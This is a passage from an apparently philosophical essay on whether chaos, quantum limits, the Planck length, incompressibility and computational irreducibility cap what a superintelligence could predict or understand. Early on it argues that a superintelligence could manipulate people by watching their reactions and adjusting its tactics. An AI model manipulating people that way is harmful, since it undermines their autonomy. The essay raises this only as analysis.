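Heninger and Johnson also say that intelligence becomes much less useful without better predictions to plan with. That underestimates how much someone can achieve by watching a system and correcting it. The rule 4*x*(1 − *x*) gives 3/4 again when *x* is exactly 3/4, but any small deviation from 3/4 doubles at each step. Suppose someone can measure *x* to within 0.001 and adjust it slightly after each step. She can wait until *x* comes close to 3/4 and then keep pushing it back, so that it never strays by more than about 0.002.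 She could do this for a million steps, even though the same measurement would let her predict an undisturbed *x* for only about nine steps.

Sensitivity to small changes helps someone trying to control a chaotic system, because small adjustments are enough. She can also redesign the system, as the owner of a pinball machine might by replacing the posts with a groove that leads the ball to a certain hole. Both methods require enough access to the system and corrections made before the errors grow too large. Nobody can yet control the world's weather this way, but a farmer can install irrigation instead of trying to predict rain a month ahead.

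The same reply applies to Heninger and Johnson's claims about people. They report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and they think chaos probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, though they say its effect on the whole brain is partly unsolved. They suggest that this unpredictability would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people. It might rule out a plan that depended on predicting someone's exact words next month, but a manipulator who can watch how a person reacts and change tactics doesn't need such a prediction.

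### Understanding why the forecast fails

Chaos can also make it hard to know in advance why a particular outcome will happen. If the ball passes to the left of the thirteenth post, the cause may have been a difference in its starting position smaller than an atom, which nobody could have measured. The explanation is much easier to find afterwards, because a video showing the ball's position after the eleventh bounce to within a tenth of a millimetre is enough to explain where it went next.

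It is even easier to understand why the forecast failed, and we can explain it without seeing the game. Each bounce multiplies the error by five, so an error the size of an atom grows to the size of a post in 12 bounces. If the posts were twice as far apart, each bounce would multiply the error by nine, and the forecast would fail after about nine bounces. As with Putnam's peg, a list of every atom in the machine would add nothing to this explanation.

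## Whether physics sets a finest level of detail

Chaos ruins forecasts because nobody knows the starting state exactly, but Laplace's demon would know it. Quantum theory seems to leave even the demon uncertain, because it generally gives only the probabilities of a measurement's results, even to someone who knows the state exactly. Physics might limit useful detail in other ways. Gravity may prevent anyone from examining lengths below about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, and events on very small scales may hardly affect anything larger.

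### Whether a finer theory could beat the quantum odds

Chemists once gave chlorine an atomic mass of 35.5, then found that it is a mixture of atoms with masses of 35 and 37, in a ratio of about three to one. The old figure was a correct average, but someone who knew which kind of atom they had could predict its mass better. Colbeck and Renner (2013) use this example in *The completeness of quantum theory for predicting measurement outcomes* to ask whether a finer theory could improve on quantum theory in the same way.

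Their answer is a theorem from two years earlier. Let *A* be the setting of a measuring device, *X* the result and *Z* any further information that a finer theory might supply. Colbeck and Renner (2011), in *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power*, argue that if quantum theory already describes the system as fully as it can, then

*P*(*X* | *A*, *Z*) = *P*(*X* | *A*).

So *Z* could not even raise the chance of a correct guess from 1/2 to 3/4, let alone determine the result. The theorem assumes that quantum theory is correct, both in the probabilities it predicts and in how it describes the interaction between a measuring device and a system. It also assumes that experimenters can choose their settings freely. By this Colbeck and Renner mean that a setting can be uncorrelated with everything outside its future light cone, the region that a light signal sent at the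 moment of choice could reach.

The proof begins with two experimenters, Alice and Bob, who each measure one of a pair of entangled particles. Each result alone is as random as a coin toss, but the two results always match if Alice and Bob measure along the same direction. Alice and Bob are so far apart that light cannot travel between them before both measurements are finished. Free choice, as Colbeck and Renner define it, then implies that the probabilities of Alice's results cannot depend on the direction Bob chooses, even for someone who knows *Z*.

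Suppose *Z* makes "up" likelier than "down" for Alice along some direction. If Bob measures along a direction 9 degrees away, his result differs from hers in only 0.6% of trials, so his chance of "up" must be close to hers. Alice's chance along a direction another 9 degrees further on must be close to Bob's, and so on. After 20 such steps the direction has turned through 180 degrees, and "up" means what "down" meant at the start. The chances of "up" and "down" must therefore have been nearly equal all along. On average they can differ by at most 20 × 0.6%, or about 12%, so someone who knew *Z* could guess Alice's result at most 56% of the time. With 2*N* steps the largest possible difference is

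2*N* sin²(π/4*N*),

which shrinks to zero as *N* grows. With 200 steps, the best possible guesser is right 50.6% of the time.

This argument covers only equally likely results. If two results have probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, Colbeck and Renner add a further measurement that splits the likelier one into three, each with a probability of 1/4. They then apply the same argument to the four equally likely results and conclude that *Z* would not have helped to predict the original result either.

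### Objections to the theorem

Ghirardi and Romano (2013), in *About possible extensions of quantum theory*, accept Colbeck and Renner's mathematics but reject their definition of free choice. John Bell proved in 1964 that if hidden facts fix the result of every measurement, some of Alice's results must depend on Bob's setting. Colbeck and Renner's definition forbids this, so it excludes every deterministic theory from the start. Ghirardi and Romano imagine two measuring devices that exchange a faster-than-light signal after Alice and Bob have chosen their settings. Such a signal is implausible, but it would violate Colbeck and Renner's condition without making either choice less free. Ghirardi and Romano suggest requiring only that the settings be independent of each other and of the state of the particles.

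Colbeck and Renner (2013), in *A short note on the concept of free choice*, replied that a choice is free if it is uncorrelated with everything except what it could have caused, and that Bell had meant the same by a "free variable". Hermens (2020), in *Completely real?*, divides this condition into two parts, that distant settings do not affect a result and that settings are independent of the hidden facts. The word "free" then matters less, because a theory that violates either part could still predict results better than quantum theory does.

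Another criticism is that the step from even to uneven odds needs extra assumptions. Landsman (2015) found this after rebuilding the proof rigorously in *On the Colbeck–Renner Theorem*. One assumption is that a small change in the quantum state makes only a small change in the finer theory's odds. Quantum theory satisfies these assumptions, but a finer theory might not. Landsman concludes that the theorem constrains finer theories but does not show that quantum theory is complete.

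Lin (2025), in *On possible extensions of quantum mechanics*, thinks the real mistake is in the same step and that the dispute about free choice doesn't affect the conclusion. Splitting a result changes the experiment, and Colbeck and Renner assume that a finer theory's predictions then change along with quantum theory's, which is close to assuming what they want to prove. On Lin's account, no one can predict results better than quantum theory does when all results are equally likely or when one is certain, but some improvement is possible in between.

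Suppose quantum theory gives a measurement a 75% chance of coming out "up". A finer theory might divide such measurements into two equally common kinds, one in which "up" is certain and one in which the odds are even. The average chance is still 75%, but the average uncertainty falls from 0.81 bits to 0.5 bits. As in the golden mean process, the better odds would not produce more correct guesses, because "up" is at least as good a guess as "down" in both kinds. Lin proves that no model in a certain class can depart further from the quantum odds than this, and conjectures that no theory can.

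Lin's models describe only pairs of particles, and they show that an improvement is consistent with quantum statistics but not that one exists in nature. The limit looks secure for even odds, provided that nobody can use the extra information to signal faster than light. Whether it holds for uneven odds remains open.

### Definite positions that nobody can exploit

Bohmian mechanics is a good test of what the theorem rules out. Louis de Broglie proposed the idea in the 1920s and David Bohm developed it in 1952. In this theory, every particle has a definite position at all times, and the quantum wave guides its motion. The wave and the starting positions together determine every result.

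Suppose an electron has even odds of going up or down in a magnet. In a simple version of the experiment, it goes up if it starts in the upper half of its wave and down if it starts in the lower half. A physicist might try to predict the result by first measuring which half the electron is in. But her measurement replaces the wave with a narrower one. The electron now goes up if it is in the upper half of the new wave, and the odds are even again. Repeating the measurement would not improve her odds.

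*Quantum Equilibrium and the Origin of Absolute Uncertainty* derives this limit from Bohmian mechanics. The derivation relies on quantum equilibrium, a condition in which particles' positions follow the probabilities given by the wave. Quantum equilibrium also hides the influence of Bob's setting on Alice's particle by averaging it out. The physicist Antony Valentini has studied what would happen without this equilibrium, and *Ontic Dynamical Locality Reduces to Bell Locality* (2026) notes that the influence might then show up in the statistics.

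Supporters of the theory disagree about how far the limit extends. Siddhant Das and Detlef Dürr used the theory to predict when particles arrive at a detector. *Arrival-time distributions as a probe of the preferred foliation* (2026) argues that, if their method is right, faster-than-light signals are possible in principle even in quantum equilibrium, and that only their proposed experiment can settle the matter. *Topics on Foundations of Physics* (2026) objects that the usual argument for absolute uncertainty assumes that Bohmian mechanics agrees with ordinary quantum theory.

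If the limit holds, it applies to prediction and leaves room for explanation. Once the electron has gone up, a Bohmian can say that it started in the upper half of the wave and would have gone down if it had started in the lower half. Standard quantum theory gives no such reason. But other interpretations explain the same result differently, and if they all give the same odds, no measurement can show which is right. A more intelligent mind might find a better argument for one of them, but it could not confirm its choice with better predictions.

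Fankhauser (2024), in *Epistemic Boundaries and Quantum Uncertainty*, considers whether one person could predict results better than others can. He imagines that a third observer, Maggie, has a box whose readings predict Alice's results better than the quantum odds do. If Maggie could reliably tell Alice what the box showed, Alice and Bob could use the readings to signal faster than light, unless the readings were correlated with their choice of settings. His proof uses the same chain of slightly different directions as Colbeck and Renner's, and he notes that nobody has a general proof for single systems.

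Fankhauser concludes that Maggie could have an advantage only if she could not share it. He thinks that in a Bohmian world she could in principle learn the hidden positions and predict every result, which is more than the argument for absolute uncertainty seems to allow. But telling Alice would disturb Maggie's own record, and she could no longer use it to predict the results. He compares her to Laplace's demon, which has to stay outside the universe it describes. Such knowledge would be of little use to science, since nobody else could check it.

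### The smallest measurable length

To examine something small, physicists need a probe with a wavelength no longer than the detail they want to see, and shorter wavelengths take more energy. The Large Hadron Collider can resolve details of about 10⁻¹⁹ metres. Without gravity, a powerful enough machine could resolve arbitrarily small details. But energy has a gravitational pull, and enough of it in a small space forms a black hole, from which the probe could return no information.

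For a probe of energy *E*, the two lengths that matter are

wavelength divided by 2π = *ħc*/*E*, and

radius of the black hole = 2*GE*/*c*⁴,

where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, *c* the speed of light and *G* the strength of gravity. They are equal when *E*² = *ħc*⁵/2*G*, and both lengths are then √(2*ħG*/*c*³), or about 2.3 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. The argument is too rough for the factor of √2 to mean much, so physicists drop it and quote the Planck length,

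√(*ħG*/*c*³) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres.

Past this point, more energy gives a coarser picture. Doubling it halves the wavelength but also doubles the size of the black hole.

C. Alden Mead reached the same length in 1964 by adding gravity to a thought experiment of Werner Heisenberg's, in which light bounces off a particle and into a microscope. *Can we measure structures to a precision better than the Planck length?* (2012) reviews his argument. The light's wavelength blurs the particle's position by about *ħc*/*E*. The light also pulls on the particle. If it spends a time *r*/*c* at a distance of about *r*, its pull gives the particle an acceleration of *GE*/*c*²*r*², which moves it by roughly

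(*GE*/*c*²*r*²) × (*r*/*c*)² = *GE*/*c*⁴.

The product of the two uncertainties is *ħG*/*c*³, the square of the Planck length, whatever the energy, so at least one of them must be as large as the Planck length. *Notes on several phenomenological laws of quantum gravity* (2013) points out that this version does not depend on a black hole forming.

Both arguments assume that the familiar laws of gravity and quantum theory still hold at about 10¹⁵ times the energy of a collision in the Large Hadron Collider. *Quantum gravity and minimum length* calls the resulting formulas low-energy approximations to a full theory that is not yet known. If gravity is stronger at short distances, as some theories with extra dimensions predict, black holes would form at lower energies and the minimum length would be larger.

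Heisenberg's original microscope pointed to a real limit, because quantum theory contains a mathematical reason why a particle cannot have an exact position and an exact momentum together. *Minimum spacetime length and the thermodynamics of spacetime* (2025) takes this as a sign that similar thought experiments about gravity are worth pursuing. *Does Quantum Gravity Happen at the Planck Scale?* (2025) replies that the case for the Planck length is weak evidence at best, because it rests on the analogy without a comparable mathematical reason. Some candidate theories of quantum gravity do supply such a reason. *Experimental Search for Quantum Gravity* (2010) reports that loop quantum gravity has a smallest possible area and that in string theory the strings blur fine detail. But nobody has confirmed either theory, and Hossenfelder mentions that testing particle collisions at the relevant energies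 would take a collider the size of the Milky Way.

Even if the estimate is right, it limits only which details anyone can examine directly. Space might still be continuous, with structure at every smaller length. Someone might also learn about that structure indirectly, much as the jitter of tiny grains in water convinced physicists that atoms exist long before any instrument could show one. This would take a theory of the smaller structure that predicted something measurable on a larger scale, and a more intelligent mind might be better at finding one.

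### Why finer physics changes so little

Such indirect evidence is hard to find, because very small structure usually has little effect at larger scales. In 1934 Enrico Fermi published a theory of radioactive decay in which four particles interact at a single point. Physicists later found that a heavy particle, the W boson, passes between them. Fermi's theory is an effective theory, which means it works over a limited range of energies and leaves out what happens beyond that range.

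The error in such a theory is easy to estimate. In the finer theory, the strength of the interaction depends on the mass *M* of the W boson and the energy *q* that it carries:

1/(*M*² − *q*²) = (1/*M*²)(1 + *q*²/*M*² + …).

Fermi's theory keeps only the 1/*M*² in front. In the decay of a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, *q* is at most about 0.1 and *M* is about 80, both in billions of electronvolts. (These units make mass and energy comparable.) The missing term changes the predicted decay rate by about one part in a million.

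In 1975 Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone proved that, in a wide class of theories, heavy particles have little effect at energies far below their masses, a result called decoupling. Physicists can therefore estimate the effect of a particle they have not yet discovered. A new particle of mass *M* typically changes what happens at energy *E* by a fraction of about (*E*/*M*)². Chemical reactions involve energies of a few electronvolts, and a particle too heavy for today's colliders might have a mass of more than 10¹² electronvolts. Its effect on chemistry would be about one part in 10²³ or less, so discovering it would not make a superintelligence better at chemistry.

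The finer theory can explain what the effective theory has to assume. Fermi had to get the strength of his interaction from experiments, whereas the W boson's large mass explains why the interaction is so weak. Some constants may depend heavily on unknown physics. The best-known case is the mass of the Higgs boson, which undiscovered heavy particles would change enormously in many theories. A tiny effect can also matter if nothing else would produce it. Physicists watch huge tanks of water for the decay of a single proton, which known physics practically forbids but some finer theories allow. Chaos can magnify a tiny difference until it changes the weather.

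### Why different materials behave alike

Materials with quite different atoms can follow exactly the same law. When water and its vapour are heated together in a strong sealed vessel, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour denser, until at 374°C the difference disappears. Close to this critical temperature *T*c, the difference in density is proportional to

(*T*c − *T*)^0.326.

Carbon dioxide's critical temperature is 31°C, but it follows the same law with the same exponent. So does the magnetism of certain crystals as it fades with warming. In every case, getting 100 times closer to the critical temperature makes the density difference, or the magnetism, about 4.5 times smaller. Physicists call this agreement universality.

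Kenneth Wilson explained it in the early 1970s with repeated coarse-graining. He grouped neighbouring atoms into blocks, worked out how the blocks affect one another, then grouped the blocks into larger blocks, and so on. Near the critical temperature, most differences between materials fade at each step. For water, carbon dioxide and these magnets, the slowest-fading difference shrinks by a factor of about 1.8 each time the blocks double in width. After 20 doublings, the blocks are about a million atoms wide and a hundred-thousandth of that difference remains.

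The number of dimensions and the symmetry of the quantity that vanishes do not fade. In a magnetic film one atom thick, for instance, the exponent is 1/8. These features are difference-makers in Strevens's sense, unlike the shape of a water molecule. Universality therefore limits which details belong in an explanation, and it gives a mathematical answer to Batterman's question about why so many arrangements of atoms behave alike. The limit applies only to the exponent, so explaining why water's critical temperature is 374°C and not 31°C still requires studying its molecules.

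Universality also does not make it easy to derive coarse laws from fine ones. Hossenfelder notes that physicists are far from deriving even the properties of molecules from particle physics. She also mentions a result, still debated when she wrote, that no such derivation is possible even in theory for one idealised system of infinite size.

### Whether there is a bottom level

In *Is There a Fundamental Level?* (2003), the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer argues that there is no good evidence that matter has a bottom level. Chemists once thought that atoms had no parts, until physicists found electrons and nuclei, then protons and neutrons, then quarks. This record fits equally well whether the series ends with quarks or never ends. Decoupling helps explain why it is so hard to tell, since quarks with much smaller parts could look almost exactly the same in today's experiments as quarks with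 none. The Planck length does not settle the question either, because it limits what probes can reveal, and smaller structure could still exist.

Some philosophers think there must be a bottom level, because each level depends on the one below for its existence and this dependence has to end somewhere. Schaffer does not think it has to end. He suggests that if the levels go on forever, people, molecules and quarks are all equally real, and none of them is the foundation of the rest.

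If there is no bottom level, a mind that kept improving would always have something new to discover about what things are made of, but it could still run out of useful things to add about larger objects. Suppose the first unknown level changed some prediction by one part in a thousand, and each level below that changed it by a thousandth as much as the one above. The infinitely many levels together would change the prediction by only about 1.001 parts in a thousand. Unknown levels may not behave this way, but the small effect of the W boson on Fermi's theory makes it plausible that they do.

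## Facts that have no short explanation

Even with exact data at the right level of detail, a mind might find that only a full listing or a full calculation explains a fact. This would limit understanding most directly if understanding something is compressing information about it, as Wilkenfeld (2019) argues in *Understanding as Compression*.

### Understanding as compression

Wilkenfeld recalls a graduate student who prepared for a logic exam by memorising an entire proof. If he had forgotten one step in the middle, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers only the rules of the system and the general strategy, and rebuilds the steps from them. On Wilkenfeld's definition, one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. What counts as useful depends on the context.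 Knowing which fonts a logic textbook uses, for example, doesn't help anyone learn logic.

Short descriptions also help with new cases. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, presents a theorem of Leslie Valiant's about this. Suppose a learner looks for a yes-or-no rule that she could write down in 100 bits, and some rule of that length is correct. She wants to be 99% sure of finding one that is right at least 99% of the time on new examples. If she finds a rule that fits all her past examples, the number she needs is at most

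(1/0.01) × ln(2¹⁰⁰/0.01) ≈ 7,400.

The number of examples a rule needs grows in proportion to its length. A rule that just listed every case would need so many examples that no cases would be left to predict.

Wilkenfeld argues that a being with a perfect memory could keep both the full set of facts and a compressed version, even though it might seem to have no reason to compress anything. He has memorised the multiplication table up to 12 × 12, for example, but he also knows how to get any product by repeated addition.

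Compression may not be enough for understanding. Early tide tables compressed long runs of harbour records, but people could use them without knowing why they worked. Wilkenfeld could answer that Newton's theory generates far more information than the tables from a short description, and that for anyone who asks "why", the useful information is about causes. But then understanding depends partly on causes, not on compression alone. It is still hard to deny the weaker claim that a general explanation of many facts has to be shorter than a list of them.

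### Most strings have no short description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of 0s and 1s is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints it and stops. Using a different programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a very low complexity, because a short program can print "01" half a million times. The first million binary digits of pi look random, but a short program can print them too. Printing a record of a million coin tosses usually takes a program about as long as the record itself.

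Simple counting proves that most strings are like the coin tosses. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits. A program that is more than ten bits shorter has at most *n* − 11 bits, and the number of such programs is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹¹ = 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ − 1.

Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 1,024 (2¹⁰) can be shortened by more than 10 bits, and fewer than one in a billion by more than 30.

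Incompressible strings are also unpredictable. If a short rule correctly predicted 60% of the bits in a million-bit string, a program could store the rule and a list of its mistakes in about 971,000 bits, so no such rule can exist for an incompressible string. Causal states compress a process's past to forecast its future, and an incompressible past would contain no pattern to base a forecast on.

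Each coin toss may have its own explanation, such as how fast the coin spun and how high it went. But a million separate explanations take up at least as much space as the million results. The limit applies to predicting one toss from the others and to explaining all of them together.

The counting argument is about all possible strings, so it doesn't show how much of the real world is incompressible. The planets' actual positions, for example, follow Newton's laws, even though most possible lists of positions follow no law.

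### Why incompressibility is hard to prove

Anyone can prove that a string is compressible by finding a short program that prints it. In the 1970s Gregory Chaitin showed that it is almost never possible to prove that a string is incompressible. His theorem applies to any formal system, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can check.

A program could go through every possible proof in the system, one after another, until it finds a proof that some particular string has a complexity above 10,000 bits, and then print that string. The program has to contain the axioms, the rules, the instructions for the search and the number 10,000. If all this takes 8,000 bits and the system proves only true statements, the search can never succeed, because if it did, an 8,000-bit program would have printed a string that no program of 10,000 bits or fewer can print. So the system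 cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above 10,000 bits, even though nearly every string of a million bits has a complexity far above that.

A faster mind using the same axioms would face the same limit. New axioms can raise the limit, but only by roughly their own length, and the mind would need some reason to believe them. Someone who tossed the coins herself can still be almost certain that her record is incompressible, but only because she knows how she made it.

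### Calculations without a shortcut

Some facts follow from a short description but only after a long calculation. Chaos alone does not make a long calculation necessary. In the chaotic rule 4*x*(1 − *x*), someone who knows the exact starting angle *θ*, where *x* = sin²*θ*, can jump straight to step *n* by multiplying *θ* by 2ⁿ. In the 1980s Stephen Wolfram suggested that many systems allow no such jump. He called a system computationally irreducible if no method reaches step *n* much faster than running all *n* steps.

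Wolfram's main examples are elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that hold 0 or 1, and at every step each cell takes a new value that depends on itself and its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Under rule 128, a cell is 1 only if all three cells were 1, so a run of 1s loses one cell at each end per step. We can therefore predict, without simulating each step, that a run of 100 will be gone after 50 steps. Under rule 110, a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 only if both neighbours are 1. This rule is also simple, but it produces patterns that move, collide and interact in complicated ways.

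With a suitable starting row, rule 110 can carry out any computation that any computer can, so no algorithm can answer every question about what it will eventually do, such as whether a given pattern will ever appear. But this doesn't prove that predicting a fixed number of steps is slow. *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata* (2021) describes automata that can carry out any computation but, if a standard conjecture in computer science is true, only inefficiently.

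*Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) reports better evidence, a proof by Turlough Neary and Damien Woods that predicting rule 110 is P-complete. The class P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of their size. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it. As *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* explains, if many processors working in parallel could solve one P-complete problem very quickly, they could solve every problem in P very quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that parallel processors can do this, but nobody has disproved it.

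*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) therefore goes too far in stating that rule 110 has to be run step by step, "without shortcuts". The proof rules out only one kind of shortcut, and only if the common belief is right. A method that reached step 1,000,000 in the time of 1,000 steps would be an enormous shortcut, but it would not be fast enough to count as "very quickly" here, so it would not contradict that belief. Wolfram's stronger claim, that most automata with complicated behaviour are irreducible, is a hypothesis based on computer experiments.

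Similar proofs exist for simplified models of physical systems. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* covers two models of a fluid in which particles hop and collide on a grid, and lists earlier results for sandpiles and magnets. The layout of the cells can affect the difficulty of prediction as much as the rule does. *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction* (2026) concerns automata in which cells never switch off once they are on. Prediction is easy for all of these automata when the cells form a line, but it is P-complete for a two-dimensional automaton built from one of them.

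All of this would matter to a physical superintelligence, though not to Laplace's demon, which calculates without limit. If the superintelligence ran a million times faster than our computers, it would reach step *n* a million times sooner, but it would still go through the same steps to get there.

### Predictable again at a coarser grain

Wolfram thought irreducible systems in nature explain why scientists find complex systems hard to understand. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, object that scientists rarely want every detail. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, treated some kinds of block as the same, and checked whether the simplified system followed an exact rule of its own. They found such a rule for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automata. They don't know whether they failed on the other 16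 for lack of computing power or for a deeper reason.

Rule 146, whose patterns look random, shows how much such a description can leave out. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and recorded a 1 only where all three cells were 1. The coarse description then follows rule 128 exactly, and each of its steps covers three of the original ones. A run of 30 1s that fills ten blocks loses a block at each end every three original steps, so it vanishes after 15. But the description omits any structure narrower than three cells. In a row of 1,000 random cells, the longest run of 1s is usually about nine cells, so after about five original steps the coarse description contains only 0s. This prediction is perfectly accurate, but the real pattern goes on changing, and the description leaves out nearly everything that made rule 146 hard to predict.

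Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld thought there was such a proof for only one elementary rule, rule 110, and the only simple rule they could reduce rule 110 to is trivial. The sequence 01010 can appear in rule 110's starting row but never afterwards, so a description that records only where it occurs is blank from the first step on.

Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, contains a better example, an automaton with 14 kinds of cell that Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik designed to imitate every other automaton. Grouping its cells in pairs gives a description with four kinds of cell, none of which ever changes. This description shows where three types of lasting structure are and leaves out everything that happens between them. The example is a little artificial because Albert and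 Culik left part of the rule undefined, and Israeli and Goldenfeld chose to have the cell stay the same in those cases.

Some details can be left out of a description without losing anything that affects the system's long-term future. In the cellular automaton rule 110, researchers could eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks of 12 cells in this way. The resulting description was shorter but still irreducible. To get a predictable one, they had to discard differences that do change what happens later at the fine level.

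### Chess endgame tables

Chess offers a case where people already have perfect answers and often no explanation of them. An endgame table lists every position with a small number of pieces and gives the result of perfect play. To find all of White's wins, a program works backwards from checkmate:

1. List every arrangement of the pieces, with White or Black to move.
2. Mark every position in which Black is in checkmate.
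3. Mark every position in which White has a move that leads to a marked position.
4. Mark every position in which Black has legal moves but all of them lead to marked positions.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no new marks appear.

The round in which a position is marked gives the number of moves to mate. Such tables now cover all endings with up to seven pieces, counting the kings.

Some of these wins follow a simple plan. With a king and rook against a lone king, White uses the rook to confine the enemy king to a shrinking part of the board, brings up the other king and gives checkmate at the edge. A beginner can learn this plan in an afternoon, and it replaces a table of many thousands of positions. Other wins take hundreds of moves, and the longest with seven pieces takes more than 500. The moves look aimless, and even strong players can't explain the purpose of most of them.

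David Manheim and Gwern Branwen, who both write about AI, argued about these tables while discussing whether people could understand a superintelligence's decisions. Manheim pointed out that people can follow most of what the best chess programs do. Branwen answered that when a table plays out a 50-move win, any feeling of understanding is largely an illusion. The moves are right because of the entire tree of possible games, with no small, self-contained reason such as a knight attacking two pieces at once. He thought there was probably nothing there for any mind to understand, however intelligent, and compared it to asking why the billionth digit of pi, or of a number called Chaitin's omega, is what it is.

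Manheim replied that the tables come from exhaustive search and not from greater intelligence. He suggested that if other important problems are like this, intelligence may help little with them, because the number of possibilities grows exponentially and good solutions become rarer. Another participant said these endgames might have an elegant pattern that nobody has found yet.

Branwen's comparisons to Omega and pi are quite different. Omega is the probability that a program chosen by coin tosses will eventually stop, and no program much shorter than *n* bits can print its first *n* binary digits. A short program, however, can print as many digits of pi as anyone wants. Endgame tables are like pi. The seven-piece tables fill many terabytes, but the rules of chess and the five steps above fit on a few pages, so the tables are extremely compressible. The long wins seem to lack a description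 that is both short and quick to use.

People can conclude too early that a calculation has no shortcut. Until 1995, mathematicians generally assumed that finding a distant digit of pi meant working out all the earlier ones. Simon Plouffe then found a formula that gives any chosen binary digit without them, although the calculation still takes longer for more distant digits.

### An answer, a method and a reason

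Aaronson distinguishes knowing an answer from knowing a method. Most people can check that 43 × 37 = 1,591, but few could name the prime factors of 1,591, though the two questions have the same content. He suggests that knowing how to answer a question means having an algorithm that answers a family of similar questions in a reasonable time. Someone who looks up a move in a seven-piece table has the answer, but the table doesn't cover positions with eight pieces. The plan for king and rook, by contrast, would still work on a larger board.

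Aaronson also describes an imaginary table that stores a suitable reply to every possible conversation of up to 10²⁰ bits. It could converse like a person, but it would not fit in the observable universe. Some philosophers argue that any program compact enough to exist would need concepts and an ability to reason in order to do as well. Aaronson finds this argument interesting but is reluctant to take a position on it.

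A problem can take a very long time to solve by search and still have a simple explanation. Aaronson's example is the task of putting 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with no more than one in each. A standard puzzle-solving program will try one arrangement after another for an exponentially long time. Researchers have proved that large classes of algorithms need exponential time for this problem, although anyone who counts the pigeons and the holes can see why the task is impossible. The program's output would show only that every arrangement had failed, and an endgame table likewise gives only the result of an exhaustive search. An answer can also be easy to look up and explain nothing, such as the 500th result in a record of coin tosses.

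It is therefore hard to tell whether a particular 500-move win has a reason behind it. A player who found a plan could prove that it works by checking it against the table. To prove that no plan exists, somebody would have to rule out every method below a certain length that runs within a certain time. That is possible in principle, but there are about 10³⁰¹ candidates of 1,000 bits alone. Computer scientists have proved that no efficient method plays perfect chess on boards of every size, but the theorem doesn't apply to a single board. Aaronson roughly estimates that solving ordinary chess would take 10⁶⁰ steps, which is far too many to carry out, but a particular ending could still have a neat method.

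The tables that count moves to mate give the fastest win, but the plan for king and rook often takes longer. Some of the endings that look patternless might also have a plan for a player who only wants to win eventually, though, as with rule 146, she would have to give up some detail to get it.

### What a stronger mind would gain

A stronger mind with better concepts would be more likely to find a short explanation where one exists, such as a counting argument based on the pigeonhole principle. Human mathematicians have surely missed many such explanations. But if a string has no description shorter than itself, a stronger mind can only remember more of it.

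Endgames are harder to classify, because a fast enough mind could work out every move from the rules of chess in an instant. On Wilkenfeld's definition, it would understand endgames extremely well, since it could generate trillions of correct answers from a few pages of rules. It would also know how the result would change if a knight stood one square to the left, which is more than a person with the table can hold in her head. But if asked why one move wins and another only draws, it might only be able to say that it had checked every continuation. A person with the table could say the same, and if the ending has no plan, there is no further explanation to find.

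## What a knower inside the world can find out

A chess player can work out an endgame by thought alone because she already knows the rules. Anyone who studies the world, even a superintelligence, has to infer its rules from limited observations, and different rules can fit the same observations. They are also part of the world they study, so their memory is smaller than the whole and their own conclusions are part of what there is to know.

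### An ideal learner

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a learner that makes excellent use of any record. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain that it combines two old principles. Epicurus advised people to keep every hypothesis that fits the observations, and William of Ockham preferred the simplest. Solomonoff's learner keeps every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives each hypothesis *ν* a starting weight of

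2^(−*K*(*ν*)),

where *K*(*ν*) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest program. Each extra bit halves the weight.

Suppose a device has printed 1 twenty times. "Always 1" fits this record, and so does "1 twenty times, then 0 forever". A program for the second hypothesis has to contain the number 20, and if that takes ten more bits, the hypothesis gets 1/1,024 as much weight as "always 1". The learner's forecast is the weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions. After each output, the learner shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted it best. Oddly, the learner expects an exception slightly more after 1,000,000 identical outputs than after 982,093, because a shorter program can specify the round number. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this as reasonable caution, since simple numbers turn up more often in the world.

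In 1978 Solomonoff proved a limit on the learner's errors. Let *μ* be the true process, and let *d* be the difference between the learner's probability that the next output is 1 and the true probability. If we add up *d*² over every forecast the learner ever makes, then on average

total of *d*² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · *K*(*μ*).

*New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key result that justifies the method for long sequences of low complexity. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) also gives the limit with the factor of one half. Rathmanner and Hutter's figure is twice as large because they count the errors for both 0 and 1, which are equal. They also allow for a small added constant.

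The proof starts from the fact that the true process is one of the learner's hypotheses. The learner therefore gives any record at least 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) times the probability that the true process gives it. On a logarithmic scale, this makes the learner's forecasts at most *K*(*μ*) ln 2 worse in total than those of someone who knew the process from the start. On the same scale, a forecast that is off by *d* is worse by at least 2*d*² on average, so the total of *d*² can't exceed the limit of *K*(*μ*) ln 2 / 2.

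### The most that better thinking can save

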